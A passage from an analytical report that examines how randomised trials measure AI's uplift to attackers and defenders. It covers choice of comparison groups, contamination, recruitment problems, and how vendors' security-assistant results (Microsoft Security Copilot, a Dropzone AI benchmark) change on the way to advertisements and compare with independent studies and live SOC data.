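| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Attack: biology problems on a computer | Internet, no AI | Correct answers | About 5% to over 17% | Scale AI, SecureBio |
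| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Attack: written plans | Search engine | Expert ratings | Material gain in one of four domains | Amazon |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 18 biologists with PhDs | Attack: written protocol | Internet, no AI | Critical failures (of 18) | 4.3 with AI, significantly fewer than without | Anthropic |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | Defence: investigating two attacks | Security software, no Copilot | Test score, time | +17 points, 26% less time | Microsoft |
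| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | Defence: investigating two attacks | Security software, no Copilot | Test score, time | Under 5 points, 23% less time | Microsoft |
| Bono and Xu | 181 administrators | Defence: fixing access and device problems | Anything but Copilot | Test score, time | +16 points, 30% less time | Microsoft |
| Bono, Cheng and Lozano | 162 administrators | Defence: reviewing sign-in rules | No agent | Score out of 4, time | 1.80 to 2.66, 43% less time | Microsoft |
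| Bono | 167 analysts | Defence: sorting reported emails | No agent | F1 score | 0.53 to 0.93, or 0.77 with a less accurate agent | Microsoft |

Attackers gained most on computer-based questions and least on long jobs they had to finish. The defender trials used short, separate tasks, most of which matched a feature of the product. Using short, separate tasks can by itself make defenders' gains look larger. Suppose a job has five steps, and AI raises a person's chance of getting each one right from 50% to 60%. A trial that scores the steps separately will show a gain of 10 percentage points. A trial that counts only finished jobs will show a gain of less than 5 points, from about 3% to 8%, although the person finishes two and a half times as many jobs.

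Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to testing attackers and defenders with the same model. In one exercise, five teams of three planned a biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. In another, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, designed a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist outperformed all the teams with one. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

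The defence result looks far better, but every team in that exercise had the model, so the time saved is the graders' guess. The two exercises also used different standards, because reviewers checked the attack plans for any critical gap, while the main result for the defence plans is their ranking against one another.

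## What the comparison group may use

The measured effect of an AI tool depends on what the people without it may use instead. Suppose analysts with an AI assistant answer 60% of the questions about an incident correctly. Analysts limited to the same console without the assistant get 40%, and analysts who may choose their own tools get 50%. The assistant's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with the console-only group and 10 compared with the group that chose its own tools.

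Both figures are correct. The assistant adds 20 points over the console alone, but a manager whose analysts already use search engines, their own scripts and a chatbot should expect a gain closer to 10.

The table extends the example to other comparison groups. All the scores are invented.

| What the comparison group has | Score | Uplift | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's console only | 40% | +20 | What does the AI feature add to this product? |
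| Ordinary tools and web search, no AI | 45% | +15 | What does AI add to the way people worked before it? |
| Any tool, including other AI | 50% | +10 | What does this product add to what people can already use? |
| The same sorted work queue, without the AI's explanations | 52% | +8 | What does the AI's advice add to its sorting? |
| An earlier model | 55% | +5 | What does the upgrade add? |
| No human at all (AI alone) | 62% | −2 | Do people improve on the AI's own answers? |

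### The groups that researchers have chosen

The 16 researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 described control groups that varied widely. Some studies allowed only basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave the control group access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures its effect relative to those older aids. The 16 studies the researchers discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and all but one were randomised. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews give little evidence about how developers choose control groups for trials they don't publish.

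Microsoft's Security Copilot trials limited the control group to the console, so the professionals did not have their usual tools. Most of the biology trials gave the control group the internet but no AI. RAND's control group of would-be hackers also had no AI.

Microsoft's trial with administrators had a more demanding comparison because it barred the control group only from Copilot. Bono and Xu chose this to make the trial realistic, and note that it makes their estimates conservative. But only a quarter of the control group used other AI tools, so the effect on the result was probably small. If ChatGPT had raised each user's score by one point out of 11, the control average would have been 0.25 points lower without it, and Copilot's gain would have been 2.04 points instead of 1.79. If everyone in the control group had used ChatGPT with the same benefit, Copilot's gain would have shrunk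 to 1.04 points. A control group free to choose its tools would probably use much more AI today than in 2024, so the same design would now be a harder test for a new product.

If an AI tool also comes with a better-designed screen, gains from the layout may be mistaken for gains from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group an identical screen with the AI features switched off. Microsoft's phishing trial used a related approach, giving its blind group only the sorted queue.

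### Subtracting results from unlike groups

Someone who wants to know whether AI helps defenders more than attackers might subtract one side's uplift from the other's. This goes wrong when the two control groups had different tools, even if both trials measured the same outcome. Let A be the score with the assistant, F the score of people free to choose their tools, and R the score of people restricted to the console. The gain over the restricted group has two parts:

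A − R = (A − F) + (F − R).

The second part, F − R, is how much performance drops when people lose their usual tools. In the invented example, it is 10 of the 20 points.

Suppose attackers succeed 35% of the time with the new system and 20% of the time when they may use anything else, an uplift of 15 points. The defenders' uplift of 20 points is 5 points larger, but their control group could not choose its tools. If it could, the defenders' uplift would be 10 points, 5 points smaller than the attackers'.

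Comparing uplift across the published trials could mislead in either direction. Microsoft's security professionals lacked their usual tools, while the control group in the trial of laboratory novices had the whole internet, so comparing those two trials makes AI look more helpful to defenders. The control group for Microsoft's administrators could use ChatGPT, while RAND's control group had no AI, so comparing those two makes AI look more helpful to attackers. The administrators gained far more accuracy than the security professionals despite the harder comparison, so differences in tasks and people must have mattered more than the comparison group.

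Ratios make the problem worse because the control group's score is the denominator. Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's trials. If the scores are percentages, a ratio of 2.53 is possible only when the control group scores below 40%. If the control group scored 50%, even a perfect plan would have a ratio of 2. A safety rule with a fixed ratio as its threshold can therefore become impossible to trigger when the control group improves.

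*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a partial remedy, a sentence template for reporting results. It has slots for the population, the AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. Without the uncertainty, Bono and Xu's main result would read: among 181 freelance administrators, access to Copilot in a two-hour exercise raised scores by about 16 percentage points, compared with administrators who could use any other tool. The template makes differences between trials easy to see, though it doesn't make the trials comparable. Nobody has yet shown that studies following the guidelines turn out better.

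### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination happens when people in a control group use AI that the study's rules forbid. The administrators who used ChatGPT did not contaminate Microsoft's trial, because its rules allowed other AI tools. RAND's rules forbade its control participants from using ChatGPT, so they would have contaminated that study if they had used it.

Control participants may use AI without knowing it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI has written some of the pages they find. An "internet only" group therefore gets some AI help, and probably more each year. Control participants may also use a chatbot after hours if the study runs for days or weeks, or learn methods from someone in the AI group. Paskov and colleagues call this second-hand exposure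 spillover, and suggest scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet.

Contamination usually makes a useful tool look less useful. Suppose an assistant raises everyone's chance of success from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly use it and a tenth of the AI group never open it. The control group then succeeds 45% of the time and the AI group 58%, so the measured gain is 13 percentage points instead of 20.

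The 13 points are the intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this as the main result because it preserves the random assignment. As a check, researchers can estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment by dividing by the difference in actual use:

13 / (0.90 − 0.25) = 20 points.

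This correction only works if the researchers know how many people broke the rules. If half of the rule-breakers in the control group went undetected, the researchers would divide by 0.775 and get about 17 points. The guidelines suggest activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings to track use.

Paying participants for good results makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat. Several of Paskov's interviewees preferred to design rewards that encourage people to follow the rules rather than rely on catching those who break them.

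### People who won't work without AI

A no-AI group also needs people who are willing to work without AI, and METR found in its trials with programmers that they are getting harder to recruit.

In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval from 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them faster. This well-known result comes from AI tools that are now well over a year old.

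METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

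The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because of who took part and which tasks they brought. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers.

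Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, an average saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six to a trial, the trial will find a saving of 10%, even if it is run perfectly.

Security trials have mostly avoided this problem because the researchers chose the tasks and the sessions usually lasted only a few hours. A trial on live alerts would be more likely to run into it, since analysts who are used to an assistant might refuse to go months without it. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Analysts who agreed to give up the assistant might also work worse than they did before they had it, so the control group would no longer represent how analysts worked without one.

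Researchers could pay people more to work without AI, but this may be expensive. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this result as weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate salaries and because employees don't capture most of the value of their work.

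### Using an earlier model as the comparison

Becker and colleagues listed several changes METR could make. Shorter sessions with higher pay would make people more willing to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from holding tasks back. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent that, but it would make the estimate less precise, and people who dislike working without AI might leave the study.

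METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which METR no longer asked anyone to work without AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for adapting an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

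This method also avoids the weakness in Microsoft's accuracy-adjusted times, because METR could compare the groups' progress on the same task hour by hour. But the pilot covered only one task, and its result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

A security team could use the same design by giving its analysts identical past incidents and assigning some analysts to the current assistant and others to the proposed replacement. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would directly help the team decide whether to switch.

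This design can miss how much gains add up across successive models. If five successive models each add 4 points to analysts' scores, five trials will each find a small gain, and none will measure the 20-point total. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Multiplying the gains from successive trials gives a rough total, but only if the tasks and the people stay similar and scores don't approach the maximum.

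The earlier model must also remain available and unchanged. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study found that the same model refused many more requests than it had when the team was planning the experiment. The interviewees want developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copy, but these models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

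### Matching the comparison to the decision

A security manager choosing a first AI assistant should look for trials in which the control group had the same tools as the manager's own team. If the analysts already use a general chatbot, the control group should have been free to use any tool. Trials that gave the control group only the console are a fair guide for a small firm whose staff have little else. For an upgrade, the useful comparison is with the version the team already uses.

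Whether a person should check the AI's verdicts depends on how well the AI does alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about harmful uses of AI, recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. SOCs could ask vendors for the same scores. A product team deciding whether to improve the explanations or the sorting needs a comparison with a sorted queue that has no explanations.

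A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers can do without it, using the internet and models anyone can already download. But if developers compare each new model only with those already available, they could release a long series of models that each add little risk while the total risk grows. Keeping a no-AI group as well, or at least its results on a fixed set of tasks, would show the total increase.

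Safety thresholds should also state the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many thresholds refer to increases in human ability without saying whether the comparison group already has AI. If a company promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises success by 15 points, a model with the invented scores above would need them when compared with the console-only group, but not when compared with people free to choose their tools.

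To judge whether AI as a whole has favoured either side, a government would need comparison groups of attackers and defenders who work without AI but have otherwise similar tools. As more people depend on AI at work, these groups will become more expensive to recruit and less representative of people who do the job.

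## Vendor-sponsored results and independent evidence

Trials of AI assistants for defenders are usually run by the company selling the product, which decides what the comparison group may use, which tasks participants do and how to score their work. The company has an interest in a favorable result, but excluding these trials would leave little evidence.

### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

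In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two simulated alerts with or without a commercial AI platform from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files stored with Amazon Web Services, and the other a run of failed sign-ins to a Microsoft account system. The control group used two ordinary monitoring products, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. According to CSA's press release (2025), experts wrote an ideal response to each alert as the basis for scoring, and CSA's own staff analysed the data.

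This basic design is sound, but published accounts of the results differ. The table compares the accuracy figures in Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* with those in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

| With Dropzone / without | First alert (Amazon) | Second alert (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 58 / 105 min | 30 / 78 min |
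| Accuracy, Dropzone AI | 97% / 68% | 85% / 63% |
| Accuracy, Virtualization Review | 97% / 86% | 85% / 81% |

Dropzone's figures show accuracy gains of 29 percentage points on the first alert and 22 on the second, so the advertised "22–29% more accurate" apparently means percentage points. The relative gains would be 43% and 35%. CSA's release reverses the two numbers, with 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. In Virtualization Review's figures, the gaps are only 11 and 4 points.

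The two accounts may use different measures. On its download page for the Cloud Security Alliance report, Dropzone AI describes the gain as accuracy in identifying required actions, but in a blog post it describes the gain as the likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion. If Virtualization Review's figures are for conclusions, the platform barely helped with the second alert.

The time saving is more reliable. It was 47 minutes on the first alert and 48 on the second, and the percentages (45% and 61%) differ only because the second alert took less time. CSA also found that people's work was less complete on the second alert, by 29% in the control group and 16% in the Dropzone group. Dropzone attributes the difference to fatigue, but the second alert was a different problem that took both groups less time, so people may have had less to write.

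The two groups' similar confidence ratings don't rule out over-reliance as a source of the gains, although Virtualization Review infers that they do. Confidence ratings can't measure whether analysts would have caught a wrong answer. Measuring that requires a trial in which some of the AI's advice is wrong, as in Bono's phishing trial.

Dropzone is inconsistent about who was responsible for the study. Dropzone AI's press release *First-ever benchmark study* (2025) calls it "the first large, independent study", and Dropzone promises "No vendor spin" on the download page. But in its post about analysts' attitudes, Dropzone writes that it commissioned the study. CSA says that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on the content. CSA's staff may well have analysed the data freely, but CSA doesn't say in its release whether it would have published a result unfavourable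 to Dropzone.

The download page also claims that "94% of skeptical SOC analysts became AI advocates", but the participants were not sceptics. They rated their attitude to AI at 8.6 out of 10 on average before they started.

### How figures change on the way to an advertisement

Microsoft published its best-known figure for novices before the researchers had finalized it. Microsoft (2023) announced in November that new analysts using Security Copilot gave 44% more accurate responses and worked 26% faster. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* (2023) repeated both figures and added results for individual tasks. In January 2024, Edelman and colleagues put the overall accuracy gain at 35%, noting in a footnote that they had revised a draft circulated in November.

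The 44% figure almost certainly comes from that draft. Edelman used it in his May 2024 slides for a trial of 149 novices with a 26% time saving, which matches the published trial. The slides also have higher figures for the written summaries than the January paper does.

| Gain for novices with Copilot | Earlier figure | January 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 44% | 35% |
| Response questions | 73% | 43% |
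| Incident report questions | 11% | 25% |
| Key facts in the written summary | 151% | 80% |
| Time saved | 26% | 26% |

After seeing the data, Edelman and colleagues adjusted their data-cleaning rules and improved the questions they gave the language model that graded the essays. The new grading questions could affect only the essays, so the drop in the Copilot group's advantage on multiple-choice questions, from 44% to 35%, must come from the data cleaning. If the Copilot group averaged 9.67 points out of 15 in both versions, the control group's average rose from about 6.7 to 7.15, and this rise of less than half a point lowered the headline result by nine percentage points.

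The researchers deserve credit for lowering their own figure, but Edelman was still presenting the old one four months after the revision, and Microsoft's announcement carries no correction. SiliconANGLE (2023) also wrongly attributed the 44% to customers in "an internal survey", when it came from a randomised trial of freelancers.

The phishing result changed more when Microsoft cited it. In a post for a security conference, Microsoft (2026) cited "independent" randomised studies in which analysts with its agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails". The 6.5 comes from Bono, who works for Microsoft, and it compares malicious emails found per minute of analyst time. Analysts with the agent caught 88% of the malicious emails and the control group caught 79%, so the analysts with the agent found 1.1 times as many.

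The same post claims that analysts worked up to 78% faster. Analysts who read the whole queue saved no significant time, so the 78% presumably counts the time saved by not reading emails that the agent cleared.

Microsoft also advertises a 30% reduction in MTTR for Security Copilot customers on a sales page. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that reduction only in the third month after adoption and no significant change in the first two. They warn that the firms willing to pay for Copilot are probably those that benefit most. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* lists the professionals' gains on three tasks but omits the response task, on which Copilot users were slower.

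In all these cases, the claims in the paper are more careful than those in the advertisement, and anyone can compare the two. A buyer who reads only the advertisement will overestimate the product, even when the trial was conducted honestly.

### What surveys of customers can show

Many vendors rely on surveys. *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, presents a poll of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 commissioned from the research firm Omdia. In the poll, 97% reported positive outcomes from AI and 98% said that it reduces alert fatigue. Rapid7 calls the research "an independent benchmark". Swimlane, which sells security automation, polled another 500 people at American and British organisations that already use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 47% of them named greater capacity as one of AI's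 two biggest effects.

These polls cannot measure uplift because they have no comparison group. They also tend to miss dissatisfied buyers. Suppose 200 firms buy an assistant, and it helps 100 of them and does nothing for the rest. If 80 of the disappointed firms cancel, a survey of the remaining 120 will find that 83% benefited, although the product helped only half of its buyers. The 97% figure for "positive outcomes" also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, so it would be the same whether AI saved each analyst two minutes a day or two hours.

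Respondents may also misjudge their own abilities, so their confidence is a poor substitute for a test. In Swimlane's poll, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Bono's trial, which involved different people and tasks, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent appeared to have cleared.

Some survey answers deserve more weight because they go against the seller's interest. In Rapid7's poll, 41% of respondents worried about over-reliance, and in Swimlane's, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. These figures don't measure how often either problem occurs, but they identify problems a trial should look for.

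Financial projections are a further step away from measurement. In one brochure, Microsoft notes that its projected benefits are for a "fictional, composite organization". For a study of Security Copilot, the research firm Forrester interviewed 11 decision-makers and surveyed 362 Microsoft security customers, only some of whom were using the product.

### Grading the evidence

A study's independence is separate from the quality of its design. A randomised trial run by the vendor is better evidence of uplift than a poll by a neutral firm, because the trial at least has a comparison group.

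| Who produced it | Examples | Seller's influence | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Microsoft's trials | Chooses tasks, scoring and what to publish | Random assignment |
| An outside body with the seller | CSA's benchmark | Commissions the study; CSA denies any influence on content | Random assignment |
| A polling firm or the seller itself | Rapid7 and Swimlane surveys | Chooses whom to ask and what to ask | None |
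| Outsiders | Tufano and colleagues on code review | None | Usually, but with few participants |

Outside researchers can have a stake in the results too. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, researchers in Japan graded 87 studies by the strength of their evidence. Some papers by Tao Ban, one of the survey's own authors, received the highest grade, which was for peer-reviewed work that analysts tested in practice. The team sensibly had colleagues with no stake in those papers assign the grades.

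The survey grades the Security Copilot trial one step lower, as vendor evidence from production. That seems generous, because the trial's participants investigated simulated attacks, and the survey has a lower grade for simulations. Few of the 87 studies received any of the grades for production or field evidence, so the shortage of realistic tests extends well beyond vendors' own products.

### Unpublished trials and missing replications

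A vendor can mislead buyers with accurate numbers by publishing only the trials that went well. Suppose a product truly raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, and each trial's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4 points. An estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 7.8 points, which happens in roughly one trial in four. If the vendor publishes only those trials, the published gains will average about 10 points, twice the true effect.

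There is no evidence that Microsoft or Dropzone has withheld the results of a trial, but an outsider would have little way of knowing. Edelman's slides describe many trials running in parallel and describe the findings as "Mostly, not all" good. If companies publicly registered each trial before it started, anyone could count the trials whose results were never published. Drug companies already have to register many of their trials this way.

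The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. Each task in the Security Copilot trials matched a feature of the product. CSA's benchmark had only two alerts, and on Virtualization Review's figures, the accuracy gain was almost three times as large on one as on the other, so a different pair could have produced a quite different headline figure.

Replication would expose both problems, but no outside team appears to have repeated any of these trials. Bono and colleagues find some support in earlier studies, noting that their 30% is close to five other estimates of AI's effect on work, which range from 23% to 56%. However, Microsoft researchers co-wrote at least four of those five studies. The studies also measured different things, including time, accuracy and the number of tasks completed, so their similar percentages are not replications of one another.

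Programming offers the closest comparison between a vendor's result and an independent one. The 55.8% time saving comes from an experiment in which programmers wrote a small web server with GitHub Copilot, and the experiment's lead author also worked on the Security Copilot trials. METR, which sells no programming tools, found that AI slowed experienced developers down on their own projects in early 2025, though it probably saved them time later that year. Writing a small program from scratch is very different from changing a large one, so the choice of task may explain more of the gap than the sponsor does.

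### The vendors' reply

Vendors can answer much of this, since only they have the data. Bono, Grana and Xu used incident records from more than 150 organisations, and Bono's phishing trial used Microsoft employees' own email. No university could get either dataset without Microsoft's help. Vendors also have the money and contacts to recruit working professionals.

Vendors also know their product, whereas an outside team might set it up badly or test a version the vendor has since replaced, and so understate what a customer would get. Random assignment limits how much a researcher with a stake in the result can bias it, because the company cannot give its tool only to the best analysts. Edelman stresses that his participants were outsiders and that they used Microsoft's real software.

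The strongest part of the reply is that Microsoft's researchers publish results unfavorable to the company. They reported that professionals responded more slowly, novices overestimated the time they saved, phishing analysts relied too heavily on the AI, and two months of live use passed without a measurable gain. A company trying to deceive readers would have left these findings out.

The candour about unwelcome findings is a good reason to take the trials seriously, but it doesn't make them independent. It is voluntary, and those findings all appear beside a favourable main result. Outsiders can't repeat the Security Copilot trials without the incidents, questions and scoring rules, which Microsoft could release without exposing any customer because the attacks were simulated. Outsiders can now get the product more easily, since Microsoft includes it in two of its large business subscriptions.

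### What outsiders have found

Five of the controlled studies of people doing defensive work appear to come from researchers with no commercial interest in the results:

| Study | Participants | Result with AI, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dozono and colleagues, naming code flaws | 22 developers | Twice as accurate, in about half the time |
| Tufano and colleagues, code review | 29 programmers | Same share of planted problems found (50%) |
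| Biolo and colleagues, repairing flaws | 8 PhD students | 8 of 16 repairs secure, against 7 of 16 |
| Basque and colleagues, reverse engineering | 24 novices, 24 experts | Novices up to 98% better, experts no significant gain |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, writing code | 22 results per condition on the harder task | 20 working programs, against 10 |

The effects in independent studies range from nothing to gains larger than any in the Security Copilot trials, so they are not consistently smaller than the vendors'. Dozono and colleagues were also testing a plug-in they had built, so they had some stake in its success.

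There are too few independent studies to tell whether vendors exaggerate the gains. All five are small and concern reading or writing code, whereas vendors mostly test work on alerts, incidents and settings. No independent group appears to have run a randomised comparison of SOC analysts with and without AI.

Repeating a vendor's trial would be the most direct test, but the repeat would have to be larger than the original. The professionals' 7% accuracy gain had a p-value of 0.04. Even if that estimate is exactly right, a second trial with 147 people would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. To have a four-in-five chance, it would need about 275 professionals, more than five times as many people as the largest of the five outside studies had.

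## Whether laboratory gains survive in working security teams

A trial in a simulated console can show that an assistant speeds up the tasks researchers set, but not whether a working team will close incidents faster or miss fewer attacks, because that depends on conditions most trials leave out.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

Participants in the Security Copilot trials received two incidents, both of them attacks, whereas a working analyst has to find the attacks first. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, published by the security training organisation SANS, reports that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts. If a team gets through 1,500 of 3,000 alerts and an assistant cuts the time for each by a quarter, it can reach 2,000. But analysts have presumably already picked the most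 worrying alerts, so the extra 500 will contain fewer real attacks, and security could improve much less than speed.

Working analysts also get interrupted. In the university SOC described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts took a median of 11.5 minutes to close a ticket after loading it into the AI assistant, but times ranged from about two minutes to five days because they put tickets aside for other alerts or went home. Saving five minutes of work barely changes how long a ticket stays open if it waits until the next morning.

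Local knowledge also matters. One SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Anyone on the team would have recognized the backups as routine. A trial set in a simulated company can't show how often a firm's own staff would have to correct such mistakes.

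Trials also last only a few hours, which is too short for habits to form. Over several months, analysts may learn when to trust the tool, give up on it, or stop checking its answers. One analyst at the university SOC eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could mean the assistant is very good, or that the analyst has become dependent on it.

### Microsoft's study of live operations

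Bono, Grana and Xu used records of 95,522 real incidents to compare 89 Microsoft customers that adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't. In the first month, adoption made almost no difference to mean time to resolution. Mean time to resolution was 13% lower in the second month, which was not statistically significant, and 30% lower in the third, with a p-value of about 0.05.

Matching compares adopters with non-adopters that resemble them, but it can only account for differences that appear in the data. A new head of security or a bigger budget could therefore still explain the shorter incidents. Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge this and present their result as evidence for an effect, without claiming to have identified its cause.

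The study also excluded incidents that lasted longer than 12 hours. This removes incidents that nobody got round to closing, but also long, difficult intrusions. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to those intrusions, which probably do the most damage.

The rule can also distort the average if the assistant changes which incidents fall under the limit. If nine incidents last one hour each and a tenth lasts 14, the rule drops the long one and the average is one hour. If Copilot cuts the short incidents to 48 minutes and the long one to ten hours, all ten count and the average rises to 1.7 hours, although every incident got shorter. If Copilot instead slowed some hard incidents and pushed them past the limit, the distortion would favour Copilot.

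Only one of the three monthly estimates is at the edge of significance, which is weak evidence. If Copilot had no effect and the months were independent, at least one of the three would reach the 0.05 level about 14% of the time. The steady rise from nothing to 13% to 30% is more persuasive, since one would expect it if analysts needed time to learn the tool, but one would also expect it if adopters were reorganising their security teams at the same time.

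A follow-up, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, looked at other measures. Among firms that adopted Microsoft's AI tools:

- analysts were 68% less likely to reopen an incident
- each incident involved 23% fewer alerts
- staff took 18% less time to classify data-loss alerts, which warn that confidential files may be leaving the company
- administrators took 54% less time to resolve conflicts between device policies

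The first figure is some evidence that the fall in MTTR wasn't caused by analysts closing incidents too early, since that should lead to more reopened incidents. This isn't conclusive, because people reopen an incident only when someone notices the mistake.

It would also be surprising if Copilot alone had cut reopened incidents by two thirds, because in the laboratory, professionals with Copilot answered questions about how to respond to an attack no better than those without it. Better-run firms may have been more likely to buy it. Bono and colleagues describe all four results as associations.

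Gaps of this kind can also be very large outside security. *Diviner* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that investigates failures in large computer systems. Across several thousand incidents, the median time to contain the problem was about a third as long when engineers had used the agent. The researchers caution that a related comparison may reflect staffing and the mix of incidents as well as the agent.

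### Ten months of questions at eSentire

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined what analysts do with an assistant, which company-wide averages don't show. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems for attacks, sent 3,090 questions to GPT-4 through a web page. The analysts were volunteers and could use the model however they liked, except that they could not enter confidential data. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems.

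About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, often in the form "what does this do". Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, and 11% were about code. A few long conversations seem to have been about CVs or performance reviews. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, sorted ten months of such questions with software instead of by hand, and estimated that about 40% were attempts to understand complex strings of text.

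Only 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to see evidence and decide for themselves. That may be right, but a model that can't look up an alert or see the company's logs is also poorly placed to give a verdict. Analysts might ask for verdicts more often from an agent that can do both.

eSentire's analysts mostly used GPT-4 to interpret commands and improve text. These uses fit the laboratory results fairly well, since the professionals in the Security Copilot trial gained accuracy on script analysis and saved the most time on written summaries. Because the analysts picked these uses themselves, this match is better evidence that the laboratory findings carry over than any similarity between percentages.

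Use grew, but unevenly. Four of the 45 analysts used the model in the first month, and 25 used it in the busiest month. One person asked roughly 600 questions, while 34 people fell into the lowest-use group. Thirteen stopped within two months. Nine of them had shown no sign of frustration and may just have been curious. Three stopped after an apparent breakdown, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal. Six others kept going for four to eight months, though some of them ran into errors too.

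Singh and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, and they say they can't tell whether the model led to better or faster decisions. But a news release from CSIRO (2025), the Australian national science agency that analysed the data, quotes one of the researchers as saying the approach "frees up time for higher-value tasks". eSentire has a commercial interest because it has built an AI product that it describes as inspired by the findings.

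### Google's test on closed incidents

The Google study of incident summaries falls between a laboratory trial and live work, because the incidents were real but already closed, and the analysts had to read each one from scratch. Kramer and colleagues compared finished summaries and also timed 15 analysts, who wrote some summaries from a blank page and others from the model's draft.

The analysts averaged 250 seconds per summary with an AI draft and 310 seconds without one, a saving of 19%. With 142 summaries, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.208). They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. Of the 13 who answered a survey afterwards, seven preferred working from a draft and five preferred a blank page.

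The times include reading the case, which a live analyst would already know. If reading took 190 seconds either way, writing time fell by half, from 120 seconds to 60. The researchers could not separate reading time from writing time. Someone who has just worked on an incident may also write the summary quickly and gain little from a draft. The artificial set-up could therefore have hidden a real gain or produced one that would not appear in live work.

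One analyst gave a reason not to save this time. Writing the summary made the analyst step back, check that every lead had been followed and remember the case later. In a study that measures only time, losing that check looks like a benefit, and any harm would appear only later, if an analyst missed something.

### Assistants built inside a SOC

Two doctoral students working as analysts at the university SOC built an assistant that gathers evidence from the SOC's tools and drafts the closing report. They offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months of a 14-month study. Almost nobody used it in the first four weeks, which produced only three tickets.

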